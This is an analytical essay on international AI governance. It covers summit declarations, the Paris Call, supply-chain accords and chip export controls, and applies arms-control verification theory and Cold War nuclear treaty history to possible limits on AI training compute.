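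The United States and Britain had different reasons for not signing the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Vice President JD Vance used his speech to attack European regulation, while European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promoted a safety-first approach, according to Hemmadi (2025), in *U.S. claims AI for its own*. Vance also warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian states. The British government wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security. The second complaint had some basis, since a note at the top of the statement limits it to civil uses. Rivalry with China may have influenced both governments, but the Trump administration also disliked regulation for domestic reasons and would probably have objected to the statement even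 without a Chinese competitor.

The United States, Britain and China all signed the final declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with more than 80 other governments and organizations. The United States was again signing joint declarations, but this one was voluntary, mostly about growth and wider access to AI, and required very little of it. An American official told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, concentrated on cooperation between France and India in his speech, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026).

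### The network of safety institutes

Cooperation on testing was narrower and more durable. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute after Bletchley to examine advanced models, and other countries did the same. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* describes an early link between two of these institutes as part of a growing network. In November 2024 ten members formally launched the network in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. The institutes then ran joint tests to find out, for example, why two laboratories could get different results from the same model.

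In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and focused more on crime and national security. In June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American institute's new instructions included assessing foreign adversaries' AI systems and protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. That September it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. In December 2025 the international network of these institutes dropped "safety" from its name as well, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

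This was partly a retreat. The earlier network's stated aim was safety, which might have led members to agree on common limits. Agreeing to measure models does not imply such limits, since a government can use the same test to restrict a model or to advertise it. But dropping the word "safety" made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, and an agreement on methods needs little enforcement because it is mostly a coordination problem. Rivalry with China gave the American center a reason to keep testing when its government had lost interest in safety as a cause. It also gave the center work that its foreign partners did not necessarily share.

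### The Paris Call

10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that on November 9, 2026, Macron chaired a call on AI with other leaders, including the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. The call led to a declaration known as the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, probably because the declaration was open to new signatures. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the American and Chinese governments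 did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

The Paris Call is more specific than the summit declarations. Its signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

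The official versions differ on verification. The French text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch text include it among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian text leaves the word out. None of them creates an inspector or a penalty. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with its contents but said it would never work without regulators to follow up (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

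The Paris Call shows that American allies will cooperate on AI safety without the United States, and that American companies will join them. Fear of China had little to do with the agreement, whose text never mentions the country. Its weakness is that most advanced models come from the United States and China, whose governments have made no commitments under it.

Britain has tried to work with both camps. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) describes how Burnham announced an AI defense partnership with the United States in September while pushing for global rules that Trump rejects. In 2027, Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (10 Downing Street) sets out Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" at the G20, under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks.

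### The supply-chain accord

The United States has been much more willing to join agreements about protecting AI technology. In December 2025 it started Pax Silica, a partnership with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other inputs to AI. Four of those five partners are in the Asia-Pacific, which fits balance-of-threat theory. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined later, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*. Even then, American policy was inconsistent. In the week of the launch, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell advanced AI chips to China, as The Straits Times reported in *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China*.

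On November 15, 2026, the United States signed another accord, the San Francisco Declaration, with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promised to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect ports, power supplies and networks, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which uses the American government's new term for AI, "super intelligence". Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that they will also set up working groups. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. A Chinese spokeswoman responded that her government opposed dividing countries along ideological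 lines.

That description doesn't quite fit all the members. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies without competitive national elections, and neither has much reason to fear China's army. They have money and energy for data centers and want American chips. India does have reason to fear China's army, since Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly border clash in 2020. Some members signed out of shared fear, while others probably signed to get access to American technology.

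The main declarations since 2023 have divided the three governments in almost every possible way:

| Agreement | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
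| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |

Rivalry with China clearly helped the San Francisco Declaration, which would have little purpose without that rivalry. It has probably hindered agreements that would limit what developers do, because American officials see such limits as helping China. How much is uncertain, since American companies and politicians have other reasons to oppose regulation.

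### Chip controls

Export controls on chips are the closest parallel to CoCom, though no committee coordinates them. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It acted alone at first, although chipmakers also need machines from ASML in the Netherlands and from Japanese companies, some of which compete directly with American suppliers. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own restrictions in 2023. That October the United States extended its equipment rules, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Rivalry with China made this cooperation possible, but the United States also pressed hard for it, so it is difficult to say how far the Dutch shared the American view of the danger.

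Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centers abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. On November 16, the day after the San Francisco signing, the Commerce Department released a rule to restrict these rentals. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that limit to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

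The rule also applies to chips that foreign data centers have already installed. An owner that later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit needs American permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centers in allied countries must therefore find out who ultimately owns their customers. If a center won't provide that information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also describes signs of a split in Washington, because the department's announcement attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National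 Security Council.

Some of the countries most affected by the rule had just signed the accord. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports new license requirements for chips going to Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for certain buyers. Israeli companies that design advanced chips must already have separate approval to qualify for the status that would spare them immediate disruption. The burden is again unequal in Singapore, where American-owned data centers can avoid the license requirement by reporting to Washington, while their Singaporean competitors generally can't.

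As in the pipeline dispute, the United States is trying to control what foreign companies do with American technology after they buy it. Its position is stronger this time because data center operators that disobey risk losing access to future chips, for which they have few good substitutes, while European factories in 1982 could build turbines without further American help. Governments may obey such a rule while looking for ways to depend less on the United States.

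The Netherlands and France strongly oppose the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would further restrict the Dutch company ASML's sales and servicing of older chipmaking machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the company would bear much of the cost of an American policy. At a meeting on December 3, 2026, eight large European companies, including ASML, announced joint projects in chips and AI to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States and China. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the meeting that both countries had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

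## Why verifying an arms limit is hard between enemies

Unlike export controls, which are meant to keep a technology away from a rival, an arms limit depends on the rival holding back voluntarily, so the other side needs a way to check that it has. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the need for this check is the main obstacle to arms control. Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of the world's output, and in principle rivals could have saved much of that money by negotiating a similar balance of power.

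Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse inspections because inspectors looking for banned missiles also see how well a base is defended, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off. They think each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret is an incomplete explanation, because a government can prove that it isn't arming by letting the other side look.

### Closed deals and open deals

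Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, an armer that could build a new weapon and a monitor that wants to prevent this. In each period, the monitor either starts a conflict or offers a way to divide something both want. "Conflict" covers invasion, sanctions and the monitor's own arms build-up, since all are costly ways to preserve its power. After an offer, the armer first decides whether to open itself to monitoring, for instance by admitting inspectors. If it stays closed, the monitor has only its own spies and satellites. The armer then accepts or rejects the offer, and rejection also leads to conflict. If it accepts, it can still invest secretly in the weapon. Success becomes public at once and lets the armer demand more from then on. If the attempt fails, the armer can try again, but the monitor may have noticed.

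The letters below simplify the paper's notation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of a payoff of 1 next period | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | Cost to the armer of one period of arming | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects an attempt that failed | To be calculated |
| M, B | Value of conflict to the monitor and the armer, before arming, if the armer is closed | 12, 4 |
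| L, N | Value of conflict to the monitor and the armer after arming succeeds | 2, 16 |
| O, Q | Value of conflict to the monitor and the armer, before arming, if the armer is open | O is at least 12, Q at most 4 |
| S | What a deal saves, compared with having no deal | 4 |

Permanent peace is worth 1 / (1 − δ), or 20, to the two states together. Without a deal, the armer will invest, because a period of arming costs 0.2 and brings an expected gain of 0.95 × 0.1 × (16 − 4) = 1.14. A test in Coe and Vaynman's appendix shows that the monitor won't tolerate this. The armer could expect about 9.1 from arming in peace, and the monitor insists on at least the 12 it would get from conflict. Those add up to about 21.1, but only about 18.6 is left to share after the cost of arming. The result is conflict, worth 12 to the monitor and 4 to the armer, so a deal would save 20 − 12 − 4 = 4.

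In a closed deal, the armer promises not to arm, and the monitor offers it a better division and watches from outside. When the alternative is conflict, as it is here, such a deal is possible only if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (N − B) − k

The left side is the most the monitor can threaten to take away, multiplied by the chance that cheating comes to light, either because the weapon works or because the monitor detects a failed attempt. The right side is the armer's expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. In the example, the left side is 0.38 + 3.42 × τ, where τ is the chance that the monitor detects a failed attempt, and the right side is 1.14 − 0.2 = 0.94. So τ must be at least 0.56 / 3.42, or about 0.16.

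The monitor gets a new chance every period, so at this rate it would catch a persistent cheat before the weapon was ready about 60 percent of the time. The detection chance it needs rises steeply if arming is faster. If each attempt to arm had a 0.2 chance of success, the monitor would need a detection chance of about 0.43.

If spies and satellites can't achieve this, the armer can offer an open deal, which has to meet two conditions. The first is the same as for a closed deal, except that τ is now the higher detection chance that inspection allows. If inspection gives the monitor an advantage in conflict, O and Q also replace M and B. The second condition is

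1 + δ × O − k + δ × [λ × N + (1 − λ) × B] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

Either side can leave an open deal. The monitor can use what the inspectors learned to start a conflict, which is worth O to it. The armer can expel the inspectors and begin arming. The deal has to give each side at least as much as it would get by leaving, which is impossible if those two amounts add up to more than 20. In the example, these amounts add up to 5.74 + 0.95 × O, so the deal fails if O is above about 15.

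If inspection shifts one point of conflict value from the armer to the monitor, making O 13 and Q 3, an open deal is possible as long as inspectors have at least a 19% chance of detecting an attempted violation. If inspection raises O to 16, no deal is possible even if inspectors catch every violation.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned nothing useful for a conflict, however tempting it was to cheat. The armer could admit enough inspectors to reassure the monitor without losing anything. Coe and Vaynman therefore blame the trade-off between reassuring the monitor and giving it information useful in a conflict, rather than secrecy itself.

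The thresholds are much less precise in real negotiations. The model assumes the monitor never raises a false alarm, and frequent false alarms would make deals harder because honest states would sometimes be punished. Governments also have to guess how much detection is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven, and the talks failed. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that both numbers were political judgments.

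### Warships and aircraft between the world wars

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the great powers' large warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty considered that unimportant.

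The same governments discussed limits on air and land forces but agreed on none. A factory that built airliners could soon build bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. Inspectors could probably have dealt with these problems. The Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1919, and even the French, who tended to be strict with Germany, admitted that the supervision had worked.

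Britain would not accept inspectors on its own territory. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", a shortage that was tolerable only while other countries didn't know about it. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to protect France against German attack, and British officials feared that inspectors would reveal how little the promise was worth. American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

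This comparison is good evidence for the theory, because much the same governments limited one kind of weapon and not the others during the same years. Hostility between them can't easily explain the difference. Cost may explain some of it, since governments could save a lot of money by building fewer battleships. The naval limits collapsed in the mid-1930s after politics changed in Japan and Germany. Warships were no harder to count than before, so easy verification may make an agreement possible without making governments want to keep it.

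### Inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear program before the war, and it concealed most of its biological program for years afterward, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. The United States could not be confident of detecting secret weapons work from outside the country, so a deal without inspections inside Iraq was impossible. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed the inspectors.

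Saddam had good reason to fear weapons inspections. The United States was helping opponents who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but a search would also reveal how he protected himself. The security office responsible for concealing the weapons programs was also responsible for his safety. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

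Much of this evidence comes from the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. It weakens the usual explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This is hard to accept because the United States invaded even after UN inspectors had returned in November 2002, entered some of the palaces and found no active weapons programs. Congress had made Saddam's removal official policy in 1998, so he might have remained a target even if he had proved he had disarmed.

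The Iraq case also differs from the model, which assumes that both sides know what inspection would reveal. American officials were largely unaware of how much the inspections threatened Saddam's regime, and they saw his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

### Why closed states have more to lose from inspection

The same inspection reveals more in a secretive dictatorship than in an open society. Where the press is free, foreigners already know much about the economy, the armed forces and political disputes, and the sites that inspectors need to visit may belong to private companies with no role in security. In a closed state, the army may own those sites, and the government may be hiding corruption, weak forces or discontented officers. A rival state can also see less of a closed state from outside, so it demands more inspections there, even though the government has more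 to hide.

Suppose that, in the worked example, spies and satellites have a 0.2 chance of detecting secret arming in an open state but only a 0.05 chance in a closed one. The open state can make a deal without admitting inspectors, but the closed state must admit them to get one. If admitting them would raise the monitor's conflict value to 16, the closed state can't make a deal at all.

In this way, a country's type of government can prevent agreements even if neither side minds the other's principles. Ideological rivalry can add to the problem, because a government that expects its rival to encourage subversion, as Haas argues ideological enemies often do, will suspect inspectors of contacting its opponents. A neutral inspector could in theory avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. But after the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq, a closed government has reason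 to doubt that an inspector would stay neutral.

During the Cold War, American officials believed their country's openness put it at a disadvantage because Moscow could learn about American forces without inspectors. The United States therefore tended to favor inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them. But open governments have secrets too, and democratic Britain was among the strongest opponents of inspection between the world wars. Coe and Vaynman predict that two open rivals will reach agreements more often than other pairs. They leave this for later research, and testing it will be difficult because open states are seldom military rivals. Closed states have also made some agreements, including SALT I, which relied on satellites, and the INF Treaty, for which negotiators redesigned inspections to reveal less.

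### Two dimensions of dual-use technology

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have examined how the trade-off varies with the technology. They point out that almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so knowing that a technology is dual-use does little to show whether states can limit it. They instead rate technologies on two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions need different production methods, how states deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. When distinguishability is low, a monitor needs more information to detect cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. When integration is high, inspectors are more likely to learn secrets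 unrelated to the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these ratings to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some technologies changed category over time, so there are 29 cases in total.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases: long-range rockets from 1970, space technology before 1970. States reached agreements with few verification problems. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and armored vehicles. Agreements mostly relied on outside intelligence or restricted inspections. |
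| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and recent drones. Almost no agreements. |

Space technology moved from the best category for arms control to the worst. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell fairly easily what Soviet satellites were for, and the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit had no verification provisions. Later, spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American space shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would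 be impossible to verify, and that the information disclosed by inspecting spacecraft could create an unacceptable risk. Bad relations between the superpowers can't fully explain the failure, because they signed SALT II in 1979, during the unsuccessful first round.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and is usually separate from other military activity. Foreign inspectors at a nuclear power program therefore learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why many governments have accepted intrusive inspections.

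The only agreement in the worst category is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system and which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale. This supports the theory, but the evidence as a whole has limits. Vaynman and Volpe did the ratings themselves, knowing which technologies states had managed to control. They also predict only modest prospects for the two mixed categories, which contain 22 of the 29 cases, so neither success nor failure in those cases would be strong evidence against the theory. Their prediction about what kind of monitoring states will accept is more useful for those cases.

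Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the worst category. Military and civilian systems may look alike until someone examines their code, and governments and companies are using AI almost everywhere. They suggest that states try to limit the use of such technologies rather than their possession, though violations then come to light only after the harm is done.

### What monitors could check about AI training

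The computer clusters that train the most advanced models are easier to observe than the models themselves. Daley places their ease of observation somewhere between that of missile silos, which satellites can count, and that of biological laboratories. A cluster with thousands of advanced chips needs a great deal of power and cooling, and its chips come from very few suppliers. But the same cluster might run a company's products, analyze intelligence and support military programs.

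Daley's test case is a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain amount of computation. Monitors checking the declarations might ask about chip inventories, network traffic and the training work itself. They could learn from the answers how fast a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its research.

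Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into checking that declared computing did what its owner said and checking that nobody is running thousands of advanced chips for several months without declaring it. They describe six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

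Governments could start using the last three fairly soon, but these probably work worst in closed states, where an engineer who talks to foreign inspectors risks prison. The technical methods depend less on people's freedom to speak, but engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey, compares the security that cloud companies already use with the security needed against a government that holds the chips, and finds that the gap is "substantial but is narrowing". *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power meters alone could leave a large amount of hidden computation undetected, although additional checks reduced it considerably.

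The most promising technical methods try to reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy by revealing only whether a state has complied. For example, a device might confirm that a training run stayed below the limit without disclosing the model or its data. But each side may suspect the other of tampering with the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's data traffic that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor.

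Daley doubts that such methods can yet protect secrets from a determined state, and warns that better analysis could make agreement harder. An AI system that detects violations from limited data may also infer secrets from the same data, perhaps years later. A government that fears this will release less data. Its rival will then be less certain and demand more access, which will increase the fear of spying.

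### Clusters that nobody has declared

A monitor that can check every declared cluster still has to know whether there are undeclared ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that outsiders could find most clusters with the power of about 10,000 or more H100 chips, mainly from satellite images, if no one tried to hide them. Smaller clusters look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried. The 10,000-chip detection threshold comes from a single public analysis with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

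Records of chip ownership help verification but have gaps. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips it counted to the companies that own them. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them and only three companies supply the fast memory they need. Tracking new chips would become harder if China built a large chip industry of its own.

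How hard it is to find hidden clusters depends on how strict the limit is. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap the computation used to train a model. The caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose the lowest cap in a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. They would also monitor any cluster with at least the computing power of 16 H100 chips. Satellites are unlikely to find a hidden cluster that small, so the draft depends heavily on tracking chips and moving them into monitored sites.

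A looser limit is easier to verify but may not stay useful for long. As training methods improve, developers can produce an equally dangerous model with less computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds that progress in distributed training may let developers use many small clusters for one large run. Negotiators would then have to keep lowering the limit, which would make violations harder to find.

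Timing also makes verification hard, because a model can be copied as soon as it is trained, and a monitor that discovers the training run afterward can prevent little. This resembles the worked example with faster arming, in which the necessary chance of detection rose from 0.16 to 0.43. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitor can still obtain restraint by offering concessions if inspection is safe enough. But a government that expected AI to give it a lasting and decisive lead would ask for very large concessions, and it is hard to see what its rival could credibly offer. Daley therefore thinks an agreement to warn each other is most plausible while neither side is confident that a lead would last.

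Interest in building verification tools grew in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues were unsure whether slowing down would be worthwhile, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they recommended faster work on verification so that the option would exist. The engineering firm Amodo, which builds verification equipment, described early trials on racks of Nvidia chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It also reported that Lucid Computing was letting a government-funded team attack its system and publish the failures. The systems in these trials are far smaller than the clusters an agreement would cover.

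Rivals may also need to develop the equipment together, since neither will readily trust a device the other designed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to make such joint research trustworthy to both sides. In a Cold War precedent, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the system for verifying the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks an AI equivalent would have to work in much shorter cycles and could begin with unofficial exercises before governments agree on a treaty.

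## When ideological enemies have agreed to limit nuclear weapons

Better verification is of little use if two governments want nothing that an agreement could give them. David Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official in President Trump's first term, thinks the United States is in that position with both of its main nuclear rivals. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that opposed worldviews rule out any useful limit on weapons. The argument has five steps:

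1. The United States is content with the existing international order and values arms control as a way to keep it stable.
2. China and Russia want to replace that order with one that suits authoritarian governments. Vladimir Putin has called this an "irreconcilable struggle".
3. Chinese and Russian weapons serve that aim, so neither government will give up weapons that matter while it keeps the aim.
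4. If such a government does sign a treaty, it is seeking an advantage and will cheat when it can.
5. Countries that share a worldview could easily agree on limits but don't need them. The United States has no use for a treaty restricting British missiles.

Trachtenberg concludes that arms control with an enemy is either impossible or harmful, and would limit diplomacy to conversation without any expectation of results.

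The claim about weapons is the weakest step in the argument. A government can want to overturn the international order and also want to avoid a nuclear war or a ruinous arms race. Whether it accepts a limit on a particular weapon depends on which wish is stronger at the time, and that can't be predicted from its worldview alone.

China and Russia would also dispute Trachtenberg's account of who wants stability. In a joint statement in May 2025, they accused the United States of damaging the strategic balance with its planned "Golden Dome" missile defense, and some nuclear powers of seeking overwhelming superiority (ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025)). They had obvious reasons to say this whether or not they believed it. But a country that is content with the division of territory can still alarm its rivals by building new weapons.

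Trachtenberg's conclusion is about "meaningful" arms control, so someone could always defend it by calling any successful treaty meaningless. A fair test would be whether an agreement stopped at least one side from doing something it would probably have done otherwise, and whether both sides mostly complied while they were still ideological enemies. Most of the cases are from the Cold War.

| Agreement | What it covered | How the parties checked | Relations at the time |
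|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | All atomic weapons and the industry behind them | An international authority with inspectors | Wartime alliance breaking up |
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct link between the two capitals | No checks needed | Eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Each side's own instruments | Starting to improve after Cuba |
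| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | International inspectors in countries without the bomb | Vietnam War; Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia seven weeks later |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other national intelligence | Improving, though the Vietnam War continued |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defenses against long-range missiles | Satellites and other national intelligence | The same |
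| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site, plus satellites | Improving after a very tense start to the decade |

### From the Baruch Plan to the test ban

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb. Under his plan, no country would be able to veto punishment for a violation, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first, with detailed controls to follow.

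Each side's plan would have left the other exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing what Soviet scientists were doing. Soviet officials also expected Western countries to dominate any international authority. The failure fits Trachtenberg's argument fairly well, and Stalin would probably have rejected any plan that kept him from getting a bomb. But Baruch was asking for much more than any later treaty required.

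In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) examines what the superpowers tried next. In July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other photograph it from the air, a plan known as Open Skies. The Soviet Union rejected it two weeks later. In 1958, the two sides stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. This informal moratorium lasted almost three years and continued under a new American president, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. McDonnell concludes that nuclear cooperation is more likely to last when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, when leaders care about the distant future, and when cheating is hard to hide. These conditions are plausible, but McDonnell's three cases are too few to show which matters most.

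During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter line. This hotline is weak evidence against Trachtenberg, because it did not limit any weapons and Trachtenberg favors open communication.

The test ban that followed in August is better evidence. Both superpowers had set off huge explosions in the atmosphere in 1961 and 1962. Neither did so again, and radioactive fallout dropped sharply. The treaty needed no inspectors because it left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. It did little to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out well over half of its nuclear tests after signing it.

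The treaty was also a way of dealing with Germany. Khrushchev had threatened West Berlin partly because he feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons and try to undo Germany's division. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that failure in Cuba convinced Khrushchev that confrontation could achieve nothing more. A test ban would make it much harder for West Germany to develop a bomb, without singling it out. In return, the West could expect the Soviet Union to leave West Berlin alone. None of this was in the treaty's text. The American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the ban might increase the American lead because the United States was better at testing underground.

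### A shared interest in keeping others out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognized five nuclear powers and committed its other members never to acquire nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s McNamara had thought as many as eight more countries might soon get them, including Sweden, Japan and Australia. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, which showed that even a very poor country could build one.

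The superpowers' main dispute was over NATO. The United States had planned a fleet of missile ships with crews from several allied countries, and the Soviet Union saw this as a step toward a West German bomb. In 1966 the United States quietly let the plan lapse. The Soviet Union stopped demanding wording that would have banned the existing practice of training allied crews to deliver American bombs in wartime. According to Cameron, both governments finally compromised because of new evidence that India was moving toward a bomb.

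In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed mostly to restrain other countries, which is easier than restraining themselves. In return, the nuclear powers promised only to pursue negotiations on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and now have nuclear weapons.

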